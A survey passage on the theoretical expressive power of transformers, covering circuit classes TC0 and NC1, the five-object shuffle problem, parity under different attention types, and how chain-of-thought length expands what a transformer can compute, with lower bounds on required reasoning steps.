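A trained network may fail at a task because of how it was trained, as Bai and colleagues' networks did when they could not learn the middle digits of a product. To show that no choice of weights would let a transformer do a task in one pass, theorists compare the forward pass with a Boolean circuit, a simpler machine that they have studied for decades.

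### Circuits and their depth

A circuit is a set of gates joined by wires that carry bits, each 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its one input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so depth corresponds to running time on a parallel machine. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length. One simple procedure must generate the whole family, because otherwise the circuits could have built-in answers to problems that no computer can solve.

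Two classes of problem matter here:

- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve when majority gates may have any number of inputs. It resembles a vote by show of hands in which one official sees the whole hall at once. A larger hall does not add rounds.
- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. It resembles a knockout tournament, where 1,024 players need 10 rounds and doubling the field adds one more.

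Parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, is in both TC0 and NC1. A logarithmic-depth circuit computes whether each pair of bits has an odd total, then combines pairs of results in the same way until one remains. A constant-depth circuit with majority gates uses one group of gates for each odd number k to check whether the string has exactly k 1s, and an OR gate combines the results. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a logarithmic-depth tree of two-input gates can compute the output of a majority gate. Most theorists believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it.

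### Why a forward pass fits into TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC0. Logarithmic precision means that on an input of n tokens, each internal value has at most c·log₂n bits, for some constant c. This is enough to point to any position in the input but too little to store the whole input in one vector. The proof replaces each part of the network with a shallow circuit:

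1. **Lookup tables.** A function of c·log₂n bits has only nᶜ possible inputs. A circuit can give each of them its own AND gate, then use one OR gate for each bit of the output. With 20 bits, this takes about a million AND gates but a depth of only 3. Such tables can compute the score between two positions, the weighting of one value, and the feed-forward network.
2. **Sums.** Attention also has to add up n numbers, once for the total of the scores and once for the weighted values. A table of all possible inputs would be far too large, but majority gates can add n short numbers, with rounding, at some constant depth D.
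3. **Stacking.** Each layer needs three tables and two sums in succession, a depth of 9 + 2D. The circuit handles all positions at the same time. With L layers and one more table for the input, the total depth is 3 + L(9 + 2D).

The length n does not appear in this total, so a longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper. The theorem applies only when the model answers directly, because a model that reads its own output runs the network again for each token. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have a similar limit, since the parallelism that speeds up training also keeps the computation shallow.

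TC0 includes multiplying two long numbers, so this limit cannot explain why networks trained only on answers failed to learn multiplication. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers whose precision stays fixed as the input grows can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class without majority gates. With logarithmic precision, and vectors that may grow polynomially with the input, they can solve everything in TC0, so the upper bound is essentially tight.

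### Shuffling five objects

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. The input is a list of n shuffles, each of which rearranges the row in one of 120 ways, and the task is to give the final order. Let s swap the first two cups, and let r move every cup one place to the right, with the last going to the front. Starting from ABCDE, the list s, r, s, r produces BACDE, EBACD, BEACD and finally DBEAC.

This is easy to do one step at a time. A person only has to remember the current order of five cups, however long the list is, but the work takes n steps.

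A parallel machine can combine neighbouring shuffles without first computing where the cups are. Doing s and then r is the same as doing a single shuffle that turns ABCDE into EBACD, and doing that shuffle twice gives DBEAC again. The machine combines the whole list in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and repeats until one shuffle is left. Each combination is a lookup in a fixed table of 120 × 120 entries, which a small circuit of two-input gates can perform. A list of 1,024 shuffles takes 10 rounds, so the problem is in NC1.

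Parity can be computed faster because the order of the bits doesn't matter, so counting the 1s is enough. The order of shuffles does matter, since r followed by s gives AEBCD, while s followed by r gives EBACD. But this alone doesn't make the problem hard, because order also matters with three or four cups, and constant depth is enough for those. Five cups are different because lists of shuffles can then imitate any NC1 circuit, as David Barrington proved in 1986.

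The construction starts with a shuffle σ that moves the cups in a cycle through all five places. For each gate, it builds a list of shuffles that has the overall effect σ if the gate outputs 1 and no effect if the gate outputs 0:

- **An input bit** becomes one instruction, to do σ if the bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0.
- **A NOT gate** takes the list for its input and adds σ in reverse. The list now has no effect if the input is 1, and the effect of a reversed cycle if the input is 0.
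- **An AND gate** uses a list P with effect σ for its first input and a list Q with a different cycle, τ, for its second. The new list is P, Q, P reversed, Q reversed. If either input is 0, its two lists do nothing and the other two cancel out. If both are 1, the result is σ, τ, σ reversed, τ reversed.

The last combination must not cancel out. Suppose σ moves cups from place 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, while τ follows the cycle 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. The four shuffles together then follow the cycle 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, which also passes through all five places. Renumbering the places turns any such cycle into any other, so the output of one gate can serve as the input of the next. With four cups or fewer, nesting the AND construction three times always leaves every cup where it started.

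Each AND gate makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth d becomes a list of at most 4ᵈ shuffles. If d is c·log₂n, the list has at most n²ᶜ shuffles, which is polynomial in n. Every problem in NC1 therefore reduces to a shuffling problem of polynomial length, which makes shuffling five objects complete for NC1. If constant-depth majority circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal.

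Together with Merrill and Sabharwal's bound, this implies that unless TC0 equals NC1, every transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision that answers directly gets some list of shuffles wrong at some length. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this result that holds even when the network's width grows polynomially with the input. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle needs only a small lookup at each step.

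### How much the theorem rules out

The conclusion depends on a belief that theorists are a long way from proving. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC0 might even equal P, the class of all problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The AI-generated proofs of 2026 have not settled this. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but the theorist Lance Fortnow explains in his blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) why it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. Trusted conjectures can also turn out to be false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes how OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis in October, after researchers had derived many hardness results from it, though not the one about shuffles.

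The theorem also concerns one fixed network at all input lengths, and it doesn't specify the length at which that network fails. The tree of combinations suggests that this length could be large. If each round took two layers, a 28-layer model could do 14 rounds, enough to combine 16,384 shuffles. So when a current model loses track of twenty shuffles, the cause must be something other than this limit, probably what the model learned.

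### Shortcuts that training can find

Liu and colleagues studied how well a shallow network can simulate an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads symbols one at a time and changes state by a fixed rule. The cups are an example, with 120 states. They call a network a shortcut if it reproduces the automaton's states with far fewer layers than there are symbols. Using the same pairing method, they prove that every automaton has a shortcut whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the length of the input.

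For many automata, a constant number of layers is enough. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that these automata can be broken down into two kinds of part: counters that return to zero after a fixed number, and memory cells that an input can overwrite. One transformer layer can simulate either kind, and the number of parts depends on the number of states, not on the length of the input. The exceptions are automata that contain something like the shuffles of five objects. Some automata need even fewer layers. With a small addition to the standard design, two layers can track a character that moves left and right along a corridor of any length with a wall at each end.

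They then trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on sequences of 100 symbols from 19 automata. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton, including the five-object shuffles. However, training was unstable, and complex automata needed more layers. These results are compatible with the theorem, since repeatedly combining 100 shuffles in pairs takes only seven rounds.

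The networks had a lot of help in training because the automaton's state after every symbol served as a training target, although they never read these states back. When Liu and colleagues hid most of the states, the transformers could fail to learn the shuffles, while a recurrent network still learned them. Intermediate states can therefore make training easier even if the model never writes them out, as the training-signal explanation predicts.

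The shortcuts also generalized poorly. On parity, the transformer's accuracy fell when a string contained an unusual number of 1s. It had apparently learned to count the 1s and then recall whether that count was odd, which fails for counts it has rarely seen. Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. A transformer trained to write out the states, with attention weighted towards recent tokens, kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

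### Parity and the choice of attention

An earlier proof needed no conjecture but applied to a weaker kind of transformer. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved that no transformer with hard attention and a fixed number of layers and heads can compute parity for inputs of every length. In hard attention, each head copies the value from the single highest-scoring position instead of averaging over many.

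The proof fixes a small share of the input bits. For each head in the first layer, Hahn finds bits that could receive the highest attention scores and sets them to the values that produce those scores, so the head ignores nearly all the others. Each vector in the first layer then depends on only a few of the remaining bits, so Hahn can treat that layer as part of the input and repeat the process on the next. After the last layer, most bits are still free, but the number that affect the network's answer does not grow with n. Flipping any other free bit changes the parity but not the answer.

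Softmax attention avoids this argument because it can average over every position. One head that weights all positions equally computes the fraction of 1s, and a feed-forward network can then determine whether their count is odd or even. Changing one symbol changes that fraction by only 1/n, so the precision has to increase with the input length n, which logarithmic precision allows. Hahn proved that changing one symbol also shifts the final vector of a softmax transformer by at most a constant times 1/n. The network therefore becomes less confident about parity as inputs get longer, but it can still be right. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a transformer that computes parity with perfect accuracy. It restores the network's confidence with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each vector and can enlarge small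 differences.

Parity can become impossible again when precision is fixed. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) analyses models that use rounded numbers and have no information about position. After enough copies of the same number have been added, rounding stops the sum from changing, so these models can count each token only up to a fixed limit. They cannot compute parity even if they generate tokens before answering. A claim about whether transformers can compute parity therefore needs to specify the type of attention, the precision and the position encoding.

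Hahn also explained why a similar result would be hard to prove for softmax attention. A proof that softmax transformers cannot evaluate logical formulas perfectly would separate a class of constant-depth threshold circuits from NC1, which theorists have been unable to do for decades.

### A bound that needs no conjecture

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proved unconditionally that a single softmax layer cannot reliably compose two functions once their tables are larger than the layer's parameters. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended this result to any fixed number of layers. They avoided the obstacle Hahn described by using the mask that hides later positions in text-generating models.

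The task is a chain of L lookups, each in its own table. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order of use, then the starting value, then a row of keys. The first lookup uses the starting value, and every later one uses the previous result and its own key. Because the keys come last, the mask stops the positions that hold the tables from reading them and combining neighbouring tables in advance, as in the shuffling tree. The positions at the end of the prompt therefore have to do the lookups in order.

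The theorem limits the product of the number of attention heads H, the dimension of each head d and the precision in bits p. This product measures how much information a position can collect in one layer. A masked transformer with L layers cannot solve the task if

Hdp ≤ n^(1/16ᴸ)

where n is the length of the prompt. With one more layer, the product needs to grow only as a power of log n. A single layer is also enough if the model writes out the L results.

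The proof treats each layer as a round of messages between groups of positions, where Hdp limits the size of the messages. After every round, Chen and colleagues identify a large set of possible tables that would all have produced the same messages. After L rounds, some of the remaining candidates for the last table lead to different answers, and the final position has no information to tell them apart. Without the mask, about log L layers would be enough for the task. Proving a comparable bound for unmasked transformers would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

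For a network with fixed H and d and logarithmic precision, Hdp grows no faster than log n. Any fixed positive power of n eventually exceeds log n by any constant factor, so every such network fails at its version of the task once the prompt is long enough. This holds whether or not TC0 equals NC1.

However, the guarantee applies only to enormously long prompts. The exponent is 1/16 for one layer and 1/256 for two. For Qwen-2.5-7B (28 layers, Hdp of 57,344), Kurtulush (2026) calculated in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that the prompt would need about 10^(10^34.4) tokens, a number with roughly 2.5 × 10³⁴ digits. The theorem proves that depth can matter more than width, but it does not predict which questions a current model will get wrong when it answers directly.

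## How expressive power grows with the number of steps

Each token a model writes adds another forward pass, so a model that answers in steps is not bound by the limit on a single pass. Since 2019, theorists have worked out how many tokens a model needs to exceed that limit and what it can compute with a given number of them.

### Counting steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, treat the number of generated tokens as a resource, like time or memory. Let f be the function by which a transformer turns a text x into the next token. Running it repeatedly makes the text grow:

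f⁰(x) = x

fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) followed by the token f(fᵏ(x))

A transformer solves a yes-or-no problem in t(n) steps if, for every input of length n, the last of the t(n) tokens it generates is a 1 when the answer is yes and something else when it is no. CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve in t(n) steps, ignoring constant factors. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log₂n is about 10 steps, n is 1,000, and n² is a million. The generated tokens can be prose, digits or an arbitrary code.

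### Any computation, given unlimited steps

The first results put no limit on the number of steps, t. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters and no external memory can simulate any Turing machine, and therefore run any algorithm. *Attention is Turing-Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) is the journal version.

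This result has conditions, which people often leave out when they shorten it to "transformers are Turing-complete". *Transformers and Turing Machines*, a set of lecture slides by Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), calls that version "too informal" and specifies that the transformer writes intermediate steps, has information about positions, and uses attention in which each head averages over only the highest-scoring positions.

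In the proof, the network also receives the numbers i, 1/i and 1/i² at position i. Merrill and Sabharwal object that a real transformer cannot hold a number like i, which grows without limit, because layer normalisation rescales its vectors. The theorem does not fix the number of steps in advance either. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that the model has to run until it writes a special token that means "accept", which never happens on some inputs.

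### Arithmetic, equations and dynamic programming

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied problems that people solve by writing steps. One was to evaluate an expression with brackets, and another was to solve a system of linear equations. To avoid fractions, they worked with remainders after division by a prime number, so that a single token could represent every number. With remainders modulo 7, a chain of thought looks like this:

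(3 + 5) × 2 − 4 = 1 × 2 − 4 = 2 − 4 = 5

Feng and colleagues prove that, unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, logarithmic precision and polynomial width can evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations of every length without intermediate steps. With those steps, a transformer with five layers of five heads each can evaluate expressions of any length, carrying out one operation per step and copying the rest. Its size stays the same, although its weights may change with the maximum length. Four layers are enough for the equations, which the transformer solves by eliminating one variable at a time.

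They extend the result to dynamic programming, a method that fills in a table of smaller problems, working out each entry from a few earlier ones. An example is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one word into another. If D(j, k) is the distance between the first j letters of one word and the first k letters of the other, then:

D(j, k) = min[D(j, k − 1) + 1, D(j − 1, k) + 1, D(j − 1, k − 1) + d]

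Here d is 0 if letter j of the first word matches letter k of the second, and 1 if not. A transformer of constant size can fill in such a table one entry at a time if the table has polynomial size and small fixed networks can compute the rules for filling it in. This theorem is further from ordinary text generation than the one about arithmetic, because each step produces a vector containing a table entry, which the model rounds to the nearest permitted value and feeds back as input without choosing a token from a vocabulary.

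In experiments by Feng and colleagues, three-layer transformers trained on a million worked examples were nearly perfect on all four tasks, while direct-answer models with three to five layers mostly scored below 60%. They present this as confirmation of the theory, but their arithmetic problems had only four to six operators. The theorem describes what happens as expressions grow without limit, so it cannot explain failure on expressions this short. The direct-answer models more likely failed to learn the task.

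### The central theorem

Merrill and Sabharwal moved from particular problems to whole classes. TIME(t) contains the problems that a Turing machine with several tapes solves in about t steps, and SPACE(s) contains those it solves using about s cells of tape. The symbol ⊆ means "lies inside". They prove that:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The upper bound on time ignores factors that are powers of log n.

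The lower bound follows from constructing a transformer that writes one token for each step of the Turing machine it simulates. The upper bound on time follows from simulating the transformer on a Turing machine. For an input of n tokens and t intermediate steps, the simulation runs n + t forward passes, each comparing the current position with up to n + t others. That makes about (n + t)² operations on short numbers, which is at most 2(n² + t²).

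The bound on space comes from a machine that stores only the generated tokens and recomputes everything else for each new token. A single pass needs about log n cells of working memory, so the tokens take up most of the space. This makes the external-memory explanation precise, since writing t tokens gives a transformer about t cells of memory and no more.

### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial chains

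If t is log n, the space bound becomes SPACE(log n). Most theorists believe this class excludes problems such as finding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a tighter bound of TC0 for chains this short.

The argument is that a wide circuit can try every possible chain at once. If the input has 1,000 tokens and the model writes ten tokens, each 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains. For each one, the circuit checks in parallel whether every token is the one the transformer would have written after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. This makes the circuit polynomially wider but adds only a constant to its depth. The same limit applies to a chain whose length stays fixed as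 the input grows. Ten written steps are therefore not enough for the transformer to work out the result of a long list of shuffles, unless TC0 equals NC1.

The lower bound implies that CoT(n), the class of problems solvable with n steps, includes every problem that a Turing machine can solve in linear time. These include all regular languages, the problems that an automaton with a fixed number of states can solve by reading its input once. The five-cup shuffle is one of them, so chains as long as the input can solve problems that direct answering cannot, again unless TC0 equals NC1. The upper bounds imply that linear chains cannot recognise every language defined by a context-free grammar, the kind that describes nested brackets, unless a method exists that does so in roughly quadratic time. Linear chains also cannot solve any problem that needs more than about n cells of memory.

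For polynomial chains, set t to nᶜ:

TIME(nᶜ) ⊆ CoT(nᶜ) ⊆ TIME(n²ᶜ + n²)

The classes on the left, combined over all values of c, make up P, the problems solvable in polynomial time, and so do the classes on the right. Transformers that write polynomially many steps therefore solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal believe this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They warn that running a large model for polynomially many steps is probably impractical. For the path problem, their construction takes about n² steps, or a million tokens when n is 1,000.

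### One token for each shuffle

The simplest case of the construction imitates an automaton. For the shuffles, the vocabulary needs one token for each of the 120 possible orders of the cups. As before, s swaps the first two cups and r brings the last cup to the front. The model first writes the starting order, then continues:

| Step | Latest token | Shuffle to look up | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
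| 1 | ABCDE | s | BACDE |
| 2 | BACDE | r | EBACD |
| 3 | EBACD | s | BEACD |
| 4 | BEACD | r | DBEAC |

The latest token is already the network's input at the current position, and a feed-forward network can store the table that combines an order with a shuffle. The difficult part is finding the right shuffle, because at step 3, for example, attention has to pick out the third item of a list that may contain thousands.

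The construction works even without position encodings, because the model can count by averaging. At step k, one head gives equal weight to a start marker and each token written so far. The marker has a value of 1 and everything else has a value of 0, so the average is 1/k. The model computes 1/j at item j of the list in the same way, so it has to find the item whose average equals 1/k.

A plain dot product cannot do this. The product of 1/3 and 1/j is largest when j is 1, so the first item would always win. Merrill and Sabharwal solve the problem with layer normalisation, which shifts the entries of a vector to an average of zero and rescales the vector. They call the result a layer-norm hash:

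φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y) / √(2x² + 2y²)

Every such vector has length 1, so the dot product of two hashes measures only whether they point in the same direction. For two numbers q and k, it is:

φ(q, 1) · φ(k, 1) = (qk + 1) / √[(q² + 1)(k² + 1)]

This equals 1 if q = k and is smaller otherwise, because (q² + 1)(k² + 1) exceeds (qk + 1)² by (q − k)². At step 3, the third shuffle scores 1, the second 0.990 and the fourth 0.997. Hashing 1/q and 1/k gives the same scores as hashing q and k.

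### Recovering the tape

A Turing machine is harder to imitate because it can overwrite its tape. Hou and colleagues' Turing programs copy the tape into every line of working, but here each token records only what changed: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. Suppose the head starts at cell 1:

| Step | Cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
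| 1 | 1 | A | Right |
| 2 | 2 | B | Right |
| 3 | 3 | C | Left |
| 4 | 2 | D | Left |
| 5 | 1 | E | Right |

To carry out step 6, the model must determine which cell the head is on and what that cell contains. It finds the position by adding up the moves. Three moves to the right and two to the left put the head one cell to the right of its start, in cell 2. The model then looks for earlier steps at cell 2, finds steps 2 and 4, and takes the symbol D from step 4, the more recent. If no earlier step had visited the cell, it would be blank.

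Attention averages the head's moves instead of adding them, so the model gets the head's position h divided by a count i that changes at every step. The hash φ removes the effect of this division, because φ(h/i, 1/i) = φ(h, 1), so two visits to the same cell have the same hash however many steps apart they are. A second hash, of a quantity that falls as i increases, breaks ties in favour of the latest visit.

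Such a transformer exists, but training may not find it. Its most important operation is finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Kraus and colleagues blamed this operation for their trained transformers' failures on longer problems.

### One token for each gate

Li and colleagues have the model imitate a circuit instead of a machine. They number the gates so that each comes after the gates it depends on, and the model writes the gates' outputs in that order. Suppose gate 3 is the NOT of input 1, and gate 4 is the AND of input 2 and gate 3. Given the inputs 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for gate 3, then reads input 2 and gate 3, which are both 1, and writes 1 for gate 4. Because each output becomes a new input token, the model needs no more layers to compute a gate deep in the circuit than one near the inputs.

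A transformer can simulate any circuit of T gates in T steps, even if each internal number has only a fixed number of bits. Polynomially many steps therefore cover P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve. P/poly is larger than P because it allows a separate, unrelated circuit for every input length. The transformer can also be different for every input length. Its position encodings store each gate's type and the source of its inputs, so a circuit with more gates needs more stored numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer, by contrast, has to use the same weights for inputs of every length.

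Li and colleagues also show that transformers with polynomial width and logarithmic precision, given T steps, solve exactly the same problems as circuits with T + 1 gates, if each gate can perform any TC0 computation. Each additional token adds one such computation over the input and all previous tokens.

Their experiments included a control that earlier comparisons had lacked. Besides models that wrote out the states and models that answered directly, they trained a third group to predict the intermediate states without ever reading them back. This group received the training signal from the steps without the extra serial computation. On the five-object shuffles, only the models that wrote out the states did well, and the others mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing. Shallow models in the third group could solve addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, at moderate lengths. This is good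 evidence that shallow networks needed the extra serial computation to track the shuffles. Liu and colleagues did get transformers with up to 16 layers to track 100 shuffles in a single pass, using similar training targets.

### Closer to real transformers

Merrill and Sabharwal's lower bound depends on four assumptions. Attention is saturated, meaning that each head divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. Masking is strict, meaning that a position attends to earlier positions but not itself, because otherwise a search for the last visit to a cell would find the current step. The network uses projected pre-norm, which lets a layer normalise a selected part of a vector. Finally, precision grows with the logarithm of the total number of tokens.

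The precision matters because the scores from the hash get very close together. At step 100, the right item scores 1, and the next one scores about 5 billionths less. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds any number within about 30 billionths of 1 to exactly 1, so it would treat the two scores as equal. Language models usually run with 16 bits or fewer.

In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein remove most of these assumptions. Their network keeps its internal values at −1, 0 or 1 and stores positions as binary digits. Any two positions differ in at least one digit, which keeps their scores well apart. Ordinary softmax attention can therefore replace the idealised kind. If the best score exceeds the next by β, the total error in the attention weights is at most 2ne^(−β), and multiplying the queries and keys by a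 moderate constant makes β large enough. A small feed-forward network then rounds any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 to that number, which stops errors from building up.

The price is a larger network. It finds the last write to a cell by binary search, which takes one layer for each binary digit of the position, so a longer computation requires more layers. This table compares the three ways of imitating t steps of a Turing machine, ignoring constant factors:

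| Method | Attention | Layers | Width | Bits of precision | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-norm hash | Saturated | Fixed | Fixed | log t | t |
| One token per gate | Softmax | Fixed | log t | Fixed | t log t |
| Binary search | Softmax | log t | log t | log log t | t |

Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a standard 16-bit format is precise enough for their method up to about 10³⁸ tokens. They also cite a 2026 construction by Jiang and colleagues that uses softmax attention with a fixed number of layers and parameters but needs exponentially many tokens.

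If a model fails on long chains, the layer-norm hash theory suggests using more precision, while the binary search theory suggests using a larger network. Brösamle and Eckstein tested both remedies on Sudoku. A six-layer model did badly after training on puzzles whose solutions took up to 16,384 tokens. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, but a model with eight layers did well. This supports their binary search theory, but the evidence comes from one task, and the extra layers could have helped for other reasons.

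### Longer chains solve strictly more problems

CoT(n²) contains everything in CoT(n), but the central theorem leaves open whether it contains anything more. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that it does. For any well-behaved function r(n) that is at least n, and any ε above zero:

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

The symbol ⊊ means that the class on the right contains everything in the class on the left, and more. Even increasing the number of steps from n to n^1.01 lets transformers solve additional problems.

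A weaker version follows from known results. A 1965 theorem shows that Turing machines can solve strictly more problems when they get noticeably more time. CoT(n) lies inside time n², up to logarithmic factors. By the theorem, that class is strictly smaller than TIME(n^2.1), which lies inside CoT(n^2.1). Transformers can therefore solve strictly more problems with n^2.1 steps than with n. This argument cannot separate n steps from n², because a Turing machine takes quadratic time to simulate a transformer.

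Le and colleagues close the gap by padding the input. Suppose that n steps could solve everything that n^1.5 steps can, and take any problem that n² steps can solve:

1. An input of 1,000 tokens takes a million steps. Add stars to the end until the input is 10,000 tokens long. The problem still takes a million steps, but a million is only 10,000^1.5.
2. By the assumption, some transformer solves the padded problem in about 10,000 steps.
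3. A transformer that receives the original 1,000 tokens can write the stars itself, in about 9,000 steps, and then act like the transformer from step 2. That takes about 19,000 steps in all, fewer than 1,000^1.5, which is about 31,600.

So n^1.5 steps would solve everything that n² steps can, and by the assumption n steps would too. Repeating the argument starting from n² extends this to n³, which contradicts the weaker version. The main difficulty is building the transformers. In step 1, the stars must not disturb the attention of the transformer that solves the padded problem. In step 3, the parts of the network that write the stars must take effect only at certain steps.

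The argument applies only to chains at least as long as the input. It also proves that harder problems exist, but the proof includes no example that people would want to solve.

### A single neuron in a loop

Li and colleagues' transformer only looks up two bits and combines them at each step. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) replaces the whole transformer with one linear-threshold neuron. The neuron multiplies each bit of the text by a weight, adds up the results, and writes 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. In a single step, such a neuron cannot even compute whether two bits differ.

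The neuron applies the same weights at every step of the loop, and each weight multiplies the bit written a fixed number of places back. Suppose the neuron writes the outputs of three gates at steps 1, 2 and 3. The connections from the first gate to the second and from the second to the third both span a distance of 1, so they would have to share a weight. Magen and colleagues avoid this by spacing the gates so that no two pairs are the same distance apart. Four gates can go at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, for example, because the distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The neuron writes 0 at the steps in between.

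Mathematicians have long known how to choose s such numbers so that the largest is at most a constant times s². The neuron can therefore simulate any circuit of s threshold gates in about s² steps, regardless of the circuit's depth. In an earlier construction by Joshi and colleagues, the number of steps grew exponentially with depth. With polynomially many steps, one neuron can compute any function in P/poly, provided a fixed procedure first places the input bits at suitable distances.

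The neuron needs many weights, on the order of ns + s² for a circuit with n inputs, which is about as many as the circuit has possible connections. The weights store the circuit, as Li and colleagues' position encodings do. Magen and colleagues used a version with real-valued outputs to imitate a network that classifies small photographs. After training on that network's internal values for 4,000 images, this version matched the network on 99.5% of new images.

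As Malach argued in 2023, much of the power of these models comes from running a network repeatedly on its own output, not from the particular network used. Even a single neuron can go beyond TC0 when run this way, whereas a transformer limited to one pass stays within TC0 however many attention heads it has. Attention still helps because it can find a token by its content. This lets one fixed set of weights work for inputs of every length, and simulating t steps of a machine takes about t tokens instead of roughly t².

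Feeding each token back into a model is not enough if the model cannot look back at what it has written. Feng and colleagues prove that recurrent networks of constant size, which also feed each token back in, cannot solve the paper's arithmetic or equation problems with the same written steps. These networks have to compress everything they have read into an internal state of fixed size.

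## How many steps are needed, and whether loops or padding can replace them

Constructions like these show that a certain number of tokens is enough for a problem, but a shorter chain might also work. One general way to rule this out is to compare running times. A pass over n tokens takes about n² operations, so if every algorithm for a problem needs time t, no chain can be much shorter than t/n². NP-hard problems therefore have no polynomial-length chains unless P = NP. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method gives almost no useful bounds for problems inside P, because hardly anyone has proved that a specific problem needs more than linear time. The useful lower bounds rely on assumptions about attention instead.

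### Lower bounds for hard attention

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, assume hard attention, in which each head reads a single position. For a fixed number of layers and heads, they prove these bounds, ignoring constant factors:

| Problem | Steps needed | Shortest known chain |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | n, writing the parity so far after each bit |
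| Product of two n-bit numbers | n | n log n, using the Fourier transform |
| Median of n numbers | n | n, listing the lower half in order |
| Reachability in a graph with E one-way links, V points and no loops | E log V | E log V, searching outwards from the start |

The bound for reachability is larger than the number of links because the input encodes each point in binary. It is still linear in the length of the input, like the other bounds.

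A transformer does not necessarily need about n tokens to read n bits, even if each head reads one bit at a time, because every bit can influence where a head attends. For example, one head is enough to check whether all the bits are 1, since it only has to look for a 0.

The actual proof begins with Hahn's method for a single pass, which fixes some input bits so that each vector depends on at most c of the rest, where c does not grow with n. In the chain of thought, each new token uses H heads in each of L layers, so fixing at most cHL more bits determines that token.

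Suppose an input has 1,000 bits, the first stage leaves 900 of them free, and cHL is 20. Fixing another 800 bits, 20 for each token, determines a chain of 40 tokens, including the answer, and leaves 100 bits free. Flipping any one of the free bits changes the parity but not the answer, so the model must get some inputs wrong. The same argument rules out every chain shorter than 45 tokens, and this minimum grows in proportion to n.

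Amiri and colleagues also trained small transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, keeping only every k-th step of the chain. The models succeeded for k up to about 3. Training can therefore shorten the chain by a constant factor, which is consistent with the theorem.

The bound does not apply to softmax transformers, since Chiang and Cholak built one that computes parity without any intermediate steps. Amiri and colleagues reply that such solutions are hard to learn. Flipping any bit changes the parity, and a transformer needs very finely tuned weights to represent such a sensitive function on long inputs. Whether a more realistic type of transformer could learn much shorter chains is an open question.

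### Lower bounds from limited information flow

Tomlinson and colleagues start from a different bottleneck, the amount of information that reaches the position where the model writes its next token. In their model, one can cut the text at any point. The part after the cut receives a summary of the earlier part, at most a bits long and made without knowledge of what follows. It can also look up at most b individual tokens from before the cut. If a and b stay fixed as the input grows, three problems need at least linearly many tokens:

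- **Majority:** deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s takes at least about n tokens, and the best known method uses n log n.
- **Triplet matching:** deciding whether two earlier numbers and the last one add up to a multiple of m takes about n tokens.
- **Reachability:** the number of tokens is at least proportional to the number of links, and at most to the square of the number of points.

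Some problems that require steps need fewer. For example, following k references through a table of n entries takes only about k tokens, however large the table is.

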